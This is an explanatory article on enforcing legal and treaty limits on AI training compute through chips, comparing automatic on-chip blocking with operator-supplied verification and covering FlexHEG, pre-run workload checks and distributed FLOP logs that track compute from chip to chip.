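# Enforcing limits on AI computing power: automatic blocking by the chip compared with proof by the operator

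## What is a compute rule, and what are the two ways to enforce it?

A compute rule is a provision in a law or treaty that applies to an AI model because of how much computation went into making it. Only developers who exceed a set threshold must report that fact, test the model or, in some proposed treaties, stop. The European Union has such a rule in force, the United States had one for just under fifteen months, and researchers have drafted several treaties that would use such a threshold as a ceiling.

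There are two ways to enforce a compute limit. Automatic blocking builds the limit into the chips, so that they block any computation that would exceed it. Verification lets the chips run anything but requires the operator (whoever runs them) to produce evidence that nothing forbidden ran, which a regulator then checks. Most of the hardware that either approach needs is still a proposal or a prototype.

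### Counting computation

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

The work in both cases is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (A floating-point number is one that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation.) The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *How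 to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms for AI treaties, points out that a rule can use either total FLOP or speed.

Language models learn from text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, which the field calls tokens. For a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

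The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

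An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic. One H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, so it would take about 475 years to train that model. Developers instead connect many chips in a cluster, with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which leading developers train.

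A second way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the running time. A study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, describes both methods. The results should agree at least roughly, so a regulator who has the figures for both can use one to check the other.

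### The thresholds in law

Under the AI Act, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. That figure was unchanged in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of 27 July 2026. The model in the example, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall 40% short, but would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. The company would then have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

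The legal total also includes more compute than the formula does. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to test the model is excluded. A meter that covered only the main training run would therefore undercount the total.

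Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also applied to clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

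Neither law set a ceiling, so a developer could train a model of any size if it met the duties for that size. Some proposed treaties do set ceilings, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Existing rules count only the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, found no regime that imposes duties based on the compute a finished model uses.

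### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. It has been a fairly good one, because models have become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the largest training runs have grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade.

Compute also has practical advantages over the other ingredients of AI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the usual ones. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find such a building above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Compute is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is public. It is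 also quantifiable in FLOP.

The concentrated supply chain also makes limits easier to enforce. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced of them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Putting a limit inside the chips would therefore require persuading only a handful of companies. Detectability depends on developers continuing to need large clusters, which is not guaranteed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this assumption in light of newer methods for spreading a training run over scattered hardware.

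Developers currently count their own compute. Under the AI Act, a company estimates its training compute and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported figure or confirm that a developer had reported every relevant run. A developer could therefore understate or omit a run without the paperwork revealing it.

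### One operator under each approach

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP. An operator with 10,000 H100s plans a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the limit. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the run would take about 87 days and would cross the limit on day 29.

Under automatic blocking, the chips stop the run by day 29 and may prevent it from starting. If the system requires the operator to declare the workload in advance, the chips compare the declaration with the limit and do not start the run. If the chips count as they go, they keep a joint tally of the computation used to make the model and block further operations when it reaches 10^25 FLOP. The operator then has a legal model with a third of its planned training. Neither method depends on the regulator noticing the run.

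Under verification, nothing stops the run on day 29, so it continues to day 87 and the operator gets its model. The chips produce receipts throughout, which are signed records of what data each chip processed and how much computation that took. When the next report to the regulator is due, the operator must present receipts that account for everything its 10,000 chips could have done in the period, including idle time, and that show no run above the limit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this compute accounting. The operator cannot meet this requirement, because a full set of receipts shows a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a set without that run leaves 87 days of the whole cluster's work unaccounted for.

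The regulator does not have to find the model, or prove that it exists. It is enough that the operator has failed to show compliance, and the penalty then comes from outside the chips, as a fine, say, or as sanctions if the operator is a state. (In practice chips break and records go missing, so the regulator would have to decide how large a hole to tolerate.)

So blocking prevents the forbidden model from being trained, while verification only exposes whoever trains one to penalties. Petrie and colleagues see a case for blocking where penalties do not deter, as with terrorist groups indifferent to punishment and states strong enough to resist it. They also note that chip-enforced rules are harder to build than records, and that they give whoever sets them great power over other people's chips at very little cost. A counting error in a receipt leads to a dispute with the regulator, but the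 same error in a blocking chip halts a lawful training run.

The two methods also need different physical protection. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, verification needs only a tamper-evident casing around the chip, so that nobody could interfere with many chips unnoticed. An inspector who finds the broken seals a month later still has the evidence. Blocking needs a tamper-responsive casing, which disables the chip before an attacker gets through, because discovering the tampering a month later would leave the operator with a month of unrestricted use.

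A chip could also block runs above the threshold unless the operator has a licence, which is a signed permission with an expiry date. That would suit a rule like the EU's, where large runs are legal but carry conditions.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Verification and blocking both rely on standard cryptography. Verification needs records that the operator cannot rewrite without detection, and blocking needs licences and rules that the operator cannot forge.

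A hash is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give a regulator the hash of its training data at the time of the run and keep the data secret. An auditor who later obtains the data can recalculate the hash, and a match shows that this is the data the operator committed to.

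A digital signature shows that a message was signed by the holder of a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a linked number, the public key, and the check fails if the message has been altered. A chip can use this method to check a licence signed by a regulator, and the regulator can check receipts that the chip has signed.

Attestation is a device's signed statement about which chip it is, what software it started with, and what it has done. The manufacturer places a private key in protected memory inside the chip and vouches for the matching public key. Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab applies this to training. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign both a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which signs the code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs can then confirm that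 this software ran in that computing environment.

A signed statement can still be false. A signature shows only which key produced it, so someone who extracts the key from a chip can sign anything, and if a meter reads low, the wrong number will still have a valid signature.

### FlexHEG, a design for either approach

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple set out the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in an April 2025 report for the British research funder ARIA. In their design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and an auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them and sign statements about them. An attempt to open the enclosure erases the secret keys and, in an optional design, blows microscopic fuses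 that permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor's firmware, its low-level software, determines which of the two approaches is used. For verification, the processor issues receipts and combines them. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, they can jointly sign a receipt for X + Y + Z, then use it to produce a signed statement that the total was below some limit L. The regulator sees only that statement, so the operator does not reveal how it trains its models. For blocking, the owner or an outside authority loads a ruleset, and the processor refuses any operation that would take a run past the threshold, including one that merges partial results from earlier runs. The chip's owner alone could control the ruleset, or a group of states could have to approve each change jointly.

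Dalrymple originally proposed blocking alone. The devices would apply an agreed ruleset by themselves and report to no one, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The 2025 report no longer proposed blocking as the only mode, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect some of what matters to a regulator, such as malicious intent, and a system with no outside checks would need nearly flawless hardware and software. The project came to treat verification as a major alternative, which suggests that pure blocking is very demanding.

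Nobody has deployed FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use but does not count its operations. One of their design goals is readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. A year after they wrote, Ansari still placed on-chip compute metering, including FlexHEG's version, in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

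## Can a chip check a workload before it runs?

A chip can check a workload in advance if the operator can state its size before it starts. The check is then mostly addition. This works for ordinary training of a dense model, but less well for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which are both widely used. In those cases, the amount or placement of the work depends on data that nobody has seen yet.

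In the method Petrie and Aarne call static declaration, the developer describes the whole computation and the guarantee processor analyses the description before anything runs. An earlier memo on the design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), listed a maximum FLOP count among the things a secure processor could determine this way.

### Adding up a declared job

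The description of the workload is a compute graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers (tensors), and each link shows where a result goes next, including transfers from one chip to another. The graph has to give the sizes of the tables but not the numbers in them, because the sizes determine the amount of computation. Multiplying an m × k table by a k × n table takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOP) in total.

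One piece of a large model could plausibly be a table of 16,384 × 16,384 parameters. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, passing a batch of 4 million tokens through it takes 2 × 4,000,000 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 2.1 × 10^15 FLOP.

On a FlexHEG-type device, the static pre-check could go like this:

1. The developer's software produces the graph for one training step and sends it to the guarantee processor, together with the number of steps.
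2. The guarantee processor calculates the cost of each operation from the table sizes and adds up the costs for one step, across all the chips.
3. It multiplies the sum by the number of steps and compares the result with the threshold.
4. If the job fits, the guarantee processor signs an approval that contains a hash of the program. If not, it refuses the job.
5. The chips load only the approved program and stop after the approved number of steps.

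Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares a dense model with 200 billion parameters and batches of 4 million tokens. One training step takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Two million steps require 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the guarantee processor allows the job. It would block a job of 2.1 million steps, which requires about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The check can run inside the operator's own building, so the regulator doesn't need to see the model's design.

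The 2-million-step job has only 4% to spare, and the formula with the 6 in it is an approximation. It leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation the longer the text. A count from the real graph would include attention and could be several per cent higher, enough to change this approval to a refusal.

The counting convention matters far more. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused instruction. AIcrowd's *flop counting model* counts that instruction as one operation, while textbooks count it as two. Under AIcrowd's convention, the refused job would come to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and pass easily, so a rule has to specify which convention applies.

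Much of the software for this already exists, though it was built for other purposes. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains how JAX, a programming framework for AI, runs a function once on placeholders instead of real data and records every operation. JAX then translates the record into StableHLO, which OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* describes as a common layer between AI frameworks and the compilers that turn their programs into chip instructions. In PyTorch, another framework, the torch.fx tool can extract a model's operations and their dependencies without running the model. *GraphNet* (2025), a large collection of compute graphs, requires this kind of extraction for every graph it includes.

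Existing programs can already do this sum. According to *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, the XLA compiler totals a graph's computation cost to decide which operations to merge. yobx's *Computation Cost Inference* documents an open-source tool that estimates the FLOP of each operation, or gives a formula if a size, such as the batch size, is not yet fixed. The tool returns no figure if the sizes are missing altogether or if it does not cover the operation. A regulator would have to treat a missing figure as grounds for refusing the workload, since otherwise an operator could hide any amount of work inside an operation that the tool does not recognise.

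### From the declaration to the cluster

An ordinary processor usually runs the training loop and sends the AI chips one step at a time. *Meganeura* (2026), a recent training framework, compiles a step into a fixed sequence and runs that sequence each time the application requests another step. CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, similarly record a series of instructions for later replay. Such a recording doesn't limit how often the operator can replay it. The guarantee processor would therefore need a counter that blocks step 2,000,001, so even a static check needs a small run-time part. The processor would also have to detect the 2.1-million-step job if the operator resubmitted it as two jobs of 1.05 million steps, with the second starting from the model that the first produced.

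The chips also do not run the graph as the developer wrote it. Software splits it into pieces for thousands of chips and adds the communication between them. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad (David Dalrymple) suggested verifying the whole cluster's computation first, then having each secure processor confirm that its local piece belongs to the approved whole.

Engineers have built tools that compare a model with its distributed version to find bugs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes one called TrainVerify, which checks that a plan for distributed training is mathematically equivalent to the model the developer specified. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a faster tool, Scalify, on Amazon's AI software in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*. Scalify rewrites a single-device graph and a distributed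 graph using rules that preserve the meaning of each. If the two outputs end up in the same class of equivalent expressions, the graphs match.

Scalify checked a model with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, whereas TrainVerify takes days. The time grew with the number of layers but not with the size of the tables or the number of cores sharing the work. The tests covered only inference because the toolchain did not export training graphs, but Zulkifli and colleagues say the technique would also work for training.

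Those numbers are encouraging for a compliance check, but two graphs that give the same output can use very different amounts of computation. For instance, one might calculate the same intermediate result ten times. To enforce a compute rule, a guarantee processor would have to count the operations in the distributed version directly, and use the equivalence check only to confirm that this version implements the declared model.

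Approving a workload also achieves little if the chips then run something else. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared execution on a small Nvidia chip with a graph prepared beforehand. Even its coarser tracing slowed AI inference by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and the method relies on drivers that a data-centre operator could alter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests an external check based on the electric current the chip draws.

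No published prototype combines these pieces into a guarantee processor that accepts or refuses jobs, although the 2024 memo forecast compelling prototypes of such chips by the end of 2025.

### When the data decide the work

A sparse mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many parallel parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This gives the model more parameters with little extra computation per token. The router chooses experts based on the token, so nobody can tell beforehand how much work each expert will get. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a standard static graph cannot describe this routing in advance.

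The guarantee processor can check a limit on total FLOP without knowing which experts the router will choose, provided the experts are equal in size and each token goes to a fixed number of them. Suppose a layer has 64 such experts and the router sends every token to exactly two. A batch of 4 million tokens then makes 8 million visits, and the processor multiplies that number by the FLOP per visit. A check that set a separate bound for each expert would be much looser. Any one expert might receive all 4 million tokens, so the check would have to allow 4 million visits to each of the 64 experts, or 256 million in total, 32 times the true number.

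The developer can also set a fixed size for each expert's input. If every expert has room for 250,000 tokens, twice its average share, the software fills the empty places with zeros and drops any tokens that don't fit. This makes the graph static again, but the experts do twice as much arithmetic as necessary. OpenXLA calls this bounded dynamism and describes it as a way to compile many operations whose output size depends on the data. StableHLO can express such bounds, though few frameworks support them. Compilers can already produce a checkable graph for some mixture-of-experts models, since Scalify verified two from the Mixtral family, the larger in about three minutes.

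Approval is also harder when a workload's data changes size. *Ab Initio Accuracy Beyond the Cutoff* (2026), a work on simulating atoms, explains that a CUDA graph replays the memory allocations and launch settings of the original recording, so the software must record a new graph whenever the tables change size. If each new graph needed its own approval, training would stall during every check. The 200-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 seconds per step on 10,000 H100s, so a check as long as Scalify's would hold up the cluster for about 130 steps. To avoid this, the guarantee processor would have to approve a range of sizes at once and count every step as if it used the largest.

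Reinforcement learning is harder to bound. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer ends when the model produces an end marker, which might come after 200 tokens or 30,000. Writing a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it about 6, so for a model with 200 billion parameters each token costs 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP. (This assumes that the rule counts the writing too, as the European Commission's guidelines do for artificial training data.)

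Suppose the developer plans 500 million answers, which turn out to average 8,000 tokens. The run uses 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP and is lawful. But if the program allows answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the lowest total that the run is guaranteed not to exceed is 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP, so the guarantee processor refuses the job. The developer would have to cut the plan to about 195 million answers for the job to be accepted, and would then use only a quarter of the legal allowance.

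A better-designed program avoids most of this loss by setting one budget for the whole run. If it stops once the answers have used 6 × 10^12 tokens, the bound is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP however long each answer is. The chips must still count tokens during the run to make sure the program stops at that point.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A more general worry about checking programs in advance comes from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

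In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any question about what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no checker can answer such a question correctly for every program. Petrie and Aarne mention both results but leave open how much they matter for AI chips.

The two theorems probably matter little for a FLOP limit, because neither covers whether a particular program, run on particular data, performs more than 10^25 operations. A checker could find out by running the program and counting, but it would then be doing the computation it was meant to vet, and for arbitrary code there may be no shortcut. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation the check needs, and it comes from allowing arbitrary code.

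A regulator can also accept a checker that refuses some lawful jobs, as long as it never admits an unlawful one. Neither theorem rules out such a checker. Similarly, the graphs Scalify verifies are correct, but it fails to verify some correct graphs.

The regulator can go further and require programs whose total computation is easy to bound. If every loop has a stated maximum number of repeats and no function can call itself, every program stops. The checker can then calculate an upper limit by adding the computation for operations that follow one another, taking the larger amount from each branch, and multiplying the amount for each loop's body by its maximum number of repeats. AI frameworks already make part of this distinction. For example, JAX source code in the documentation of Objax, a library built on JAX, handles a loop differently if its number of repeats is known when JAX records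 the program.

Rice's theorem is more of a problem for rules that depend on a job's purpose. A limit on training compute exempts inference, but a large inference service can exceed 10^25 FLOP if it runs long enough. The guarantee processor must either tell the two apart or treat all large jobs as training and refuse lawful services. Training is easy to recognize in ordinary code because it has a backward pass and updates the parameters, but an operator who wanted to disguise it would try to write code that hides these steps.

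Loose bounds affect almost only the largest developers. If the bound is four times the computation a job actually uses, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would wrongly block only jobs that use between 2.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A university lab's jobs would be too small to be affected. A company working just under the limit would lose up to three quarters of its allowance, unless it rewrote its software to make the bound tighter.

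### Access only through an approved framework

Petrie and Aarne also describe a stricter arrangement, in which developers can use the chips only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework could leave out open-ended loops, allocate the chips itself and make developers enter the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, as parameters. Developers could then write only programs for which the checker can calculate an upper limit on computation, and the checker would raise fewer false alarms over ambiguous code.

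Checking a workload before it runs is feasible because AI chips perform few kinds of operation. Google's AI chips, for example, mainly support tensor operations, arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials. A library of approved operations, each listed with the amount of computation it requires, could therefore cover many ordinary workloads.

This certainty would require developers to rewrite code and would slow their experiments. Frontier companies write their own low-level routines, called kernels, to make the hardware run faster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, has published a library for sending tokens to experts. Under a restricted framework, someone would have to review each new kernel and decide how much computation it counts as before anyone could use it. Frameworks such as PyTorch can also generate kernels while a program runs, and Lindenmeier and colleagues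 note that a graph prepared in advance cannot cover those. The approved framework would have to generate them beforehand, or the regulator would have to trust the compiler as well.

JAX users already bear some of this burden, because JAX does not record operations whose output size depends on the data and they have to work around that. Adapting an existing framework would disrupt developers least, but Petrie and Aarne warn that code written without security in mind may contain vulnerabilities. The restriction also fails if an operator can send instructions to the chip by another route, so it works only on a design like FlexHEG, where every instruction passes through the guarantee processor.

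Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic declaration instead for their most ambitious research project. The developer declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor checks it and adds it to a log, so nobody has to predict which expert will process a token or how long an answer will be. But a job too large for the limit can start and use up months of a cluster's time before the chips stop it.

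## How would thousands of chips count the operations of one training run?

Each chip would keep a list of how much computation every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and would send that list with any data it passes on. Petrie and Aarne sketched this method in 2025. It gives a running total for one model, however many chips work on it, and the list is usually small enough to send. The method depends on an honest count from every chip, which current hardware can't guarantee if the operator is hostile. It also needs some control over data from outside the cluster, which could contain the results of uncounted work.

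### Why each chip's own total is not enough

A separate cap on each chip would not reliably limit the size of a training run. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a regulator caps every chip at 10^21 FLOP, which is an equal share for an operator with 10,000 chips. An operator with 30,000 chips could then train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without any chip exceeding its cap. An H100 that only answered customers' questions would reach the same cap after 29 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses caps built into chips, warns that operators could evade them by splitting a large run into many small ones.

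Adding up the operations of every chip in a building doesn't work either, because the chips may be working on several models. The total includes every operation, whatever the training method, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can't show what particular operations were used for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, when the whole building is training one model. A developer could also describe the stages of one run as unrelated runs. The count therefore has to follow the data from chip to chip and from job to job.

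### Counting on one chip

The local count could come from performance counters, from the code sent to the chip, or from its power use.

Performance counters are circuits that record a chip's activity, mainly to help engineers find bottlenecks. One counter on Nvidia chips gives the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were busy. An H100 has 132 processing cores, each capable of 4,096 FLOP per cycle in the common 16-bit number format. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip's maximum rate is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the units are busy 40% of the time, the chip runs at roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the rate used in the earlier examples.

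Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, compared such readings with the figures from developers' own software in 608 training jobs at Nvidia. Average utilisation was 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software, but in individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average reading. The largest gaps came from errors in the software, which had overstated the computation about threefold in one group of mixture-of-experts jobs. The counters are therefore probably a better basis for a rule than the software's figures, at least if nobody interferes with the counters.

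They include some work that a law might leave out. Chips process tables in tiles of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros. For large tables, this padding added 2% to 5% on average and up to 12% in the worst cases. Chips also recalculate some intermediate results to save memory, and the European Commission excludes this recalculation from its definition of training compute. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so these discrepancies may not matter much for a report. But if chips blocked runs automatically at 10^25 FLOP, a count 25% too high would stop a run at 8 × 10^24.

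Number formats could cause a larger error. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally. A guarantee processor that measured only the number of busy cycles could be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's profiling software can read separate counters for each format, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, which would stretch a one-day job to between 13 and 54 days.

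Security is a further problem. Ansari rates existing counters as the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because firmware interfaces can reach them and their designers intended them for debugging. A tamper-resistant way of reading them does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

The guarantee processor could instead calculate the count from the code. For one family of Nvidia's matrix routines, Pedersen and colleagues could predict the number of operations to within 1,000 FLOP from the tile sizes in the routine's name. For two other families, they had to inspect the code while it ran. An operator can give a routine any name, so the guarantee processor would have to identify each routine from its code, for instance by a hash. It would also have to read every instruction and rely on the chip to carry out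 each one as written. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking that the chip has done so by recalculating randomly chosen parts of the results.

Power use is difficult to fake without physical changes, but it gives the least precise count. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) found that, in training limited by computing speed, power rises linearly with the rate of computation when the chip type, number format and batch size are fixed. But a hostile operator can change the energy per operation by changing the number format and the numbers themselves, so a power reading alone puts only a loose bound on the count. It is more useful as a check on one of the other sources.

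### Passing the log from chip to chip

The distributed algorithm starts from these local counts and has four steps:

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again, so that no earlier results remain.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new identity for the session and sets its own count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every source it knows of, with a count for each.
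4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources missing from its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Adding up the entries in a chip's log gives the number of operations that could have contributed to the data on that chip. A blocking system would compare this sum with the limit, and a verification system would sign it for the regulator.

A single running total, though simpler, would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip. The second performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. With separate entries for each chip, the first chip logs 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the second, which add up to the correct 3,000.

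A case with three chips shows why the guarantee processor keeps the higher count:

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Log at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 500 operations | A 500 | B 0 | C 0 |
| A sends data to B | A 500 | A 500, B 0 | C 0 |
| B performs 300 operations | A 500 | A 500, B 300 | C 0 |
| A performs 200 more | A 700 | A 500, B 300 | C 0 |
| A and B both send data to C | A 700 | A 500, B 300 | A 700, B 300, C 0 |
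| C performs 400 operations | A 700 | A 500, B 300 | A 700, B 300, C 400 |

C receives two counts for A, 500 through B and 700 directly from A. The 700 already includes the 500, so C keeps only the 700, and its log adds up to the correct total of 1,400. If each chip kept only a single running total, C would have added 800 from B, 700 from A and its own 400 to get 1,900.

If A now performs another 100 operations, C's log stays at 1,400, which is also correct because the new work can't have affected anything C holds. In ordinary training the logs never fall far behind, because the chips exchange results at every step. One step of the 200-billion-parameter model discussed earlier takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^25 limit.

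A chip's count includes every operation it has performed since it was switched on. If a chip is used to serve customers for a month and then used in a training run without a restart, that month's operations count towards the new model. The operator can avoid this by power-cycling chips between jobs. When a finished or half-finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processors can attach a signed certificate containing the detailed log, so a later job can start from the correct count.

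The certificate also helps when a developer merges models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each, and merges them. Both versions' logs contain the same entries for the base model, so those entries are counted once and the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the certificates gave only totals, each would show 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding them would count the base model twice and give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model would seem to break the limit. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting a shared base model only once.

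But the log's total doesn't always match the total under the legal definition. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a "parent" model. The log includes the compute used to train the parent, because the parent's output influences the new model, but the European Commission does not count it. With a parent of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a new model of 3 × 10^24, the log would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the limit, even if the legal total were well below it. A rule enforced this way would need either a broader definition or an approved way to subtract the parent's share.

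The log can also undercount operations. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to write artificial training examples. Some of that work counts under the Commission's guidelines.

### The size of the log

Each chip's entry needs 16 bytes for its identity and 12 bytes for its count, or 28 bytes. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 8 × 10^28, well above any limit in the proposed treaties. A log for 10,000 chips would therefore take up 280 kilobytes, and a log for a million sources would take up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. But they estimate that a complete record of the operations on a million chips would grow by about 10 gigabytes every second.

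They consider 30 megabytes insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. It would add only 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer, but it would make a one-megabyte message 31 times as large. In very large clusters, intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips, so that other chips wouldn't need an entry for each chip in a group.

Restarts make the log longer because each power-cycled chip gets a new identity. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption had led to power-cycling all the chips, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 210 megabytes. Power-cycling only the failed machines would have added very little.

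Long transfers need an extra rule because the log is sent first, and the chip might then do more work that affects the data still waiting to go out. The guarantee processor can add an allowance for this work to the log in advance and halt the transfer if the chip exceeds it. Incoming data waits until the transfer is complete. A chip working at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would need an allowance of 4 × 10^12 FLOP for a transfer lasting a hundredth of a second. These allowances don't build up over the run, because the receiver keeps the highest count rather than adding successive counts together.

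### Data from outside the system

An operator could train a model to just under the limit, copy its parameters to an ordinary disk without the certificate, restart the chips with their count at zero, and load the parameters as "training data". Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". The file could be easy to hide among real training data. A model with 250 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A text collection of 20 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the parameters would be about 0.6% of the data.

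To prevent this, the guarantee processor would log the amount and hash of any data from outside. The operator would then have to show where the data came from, or wait before using it.

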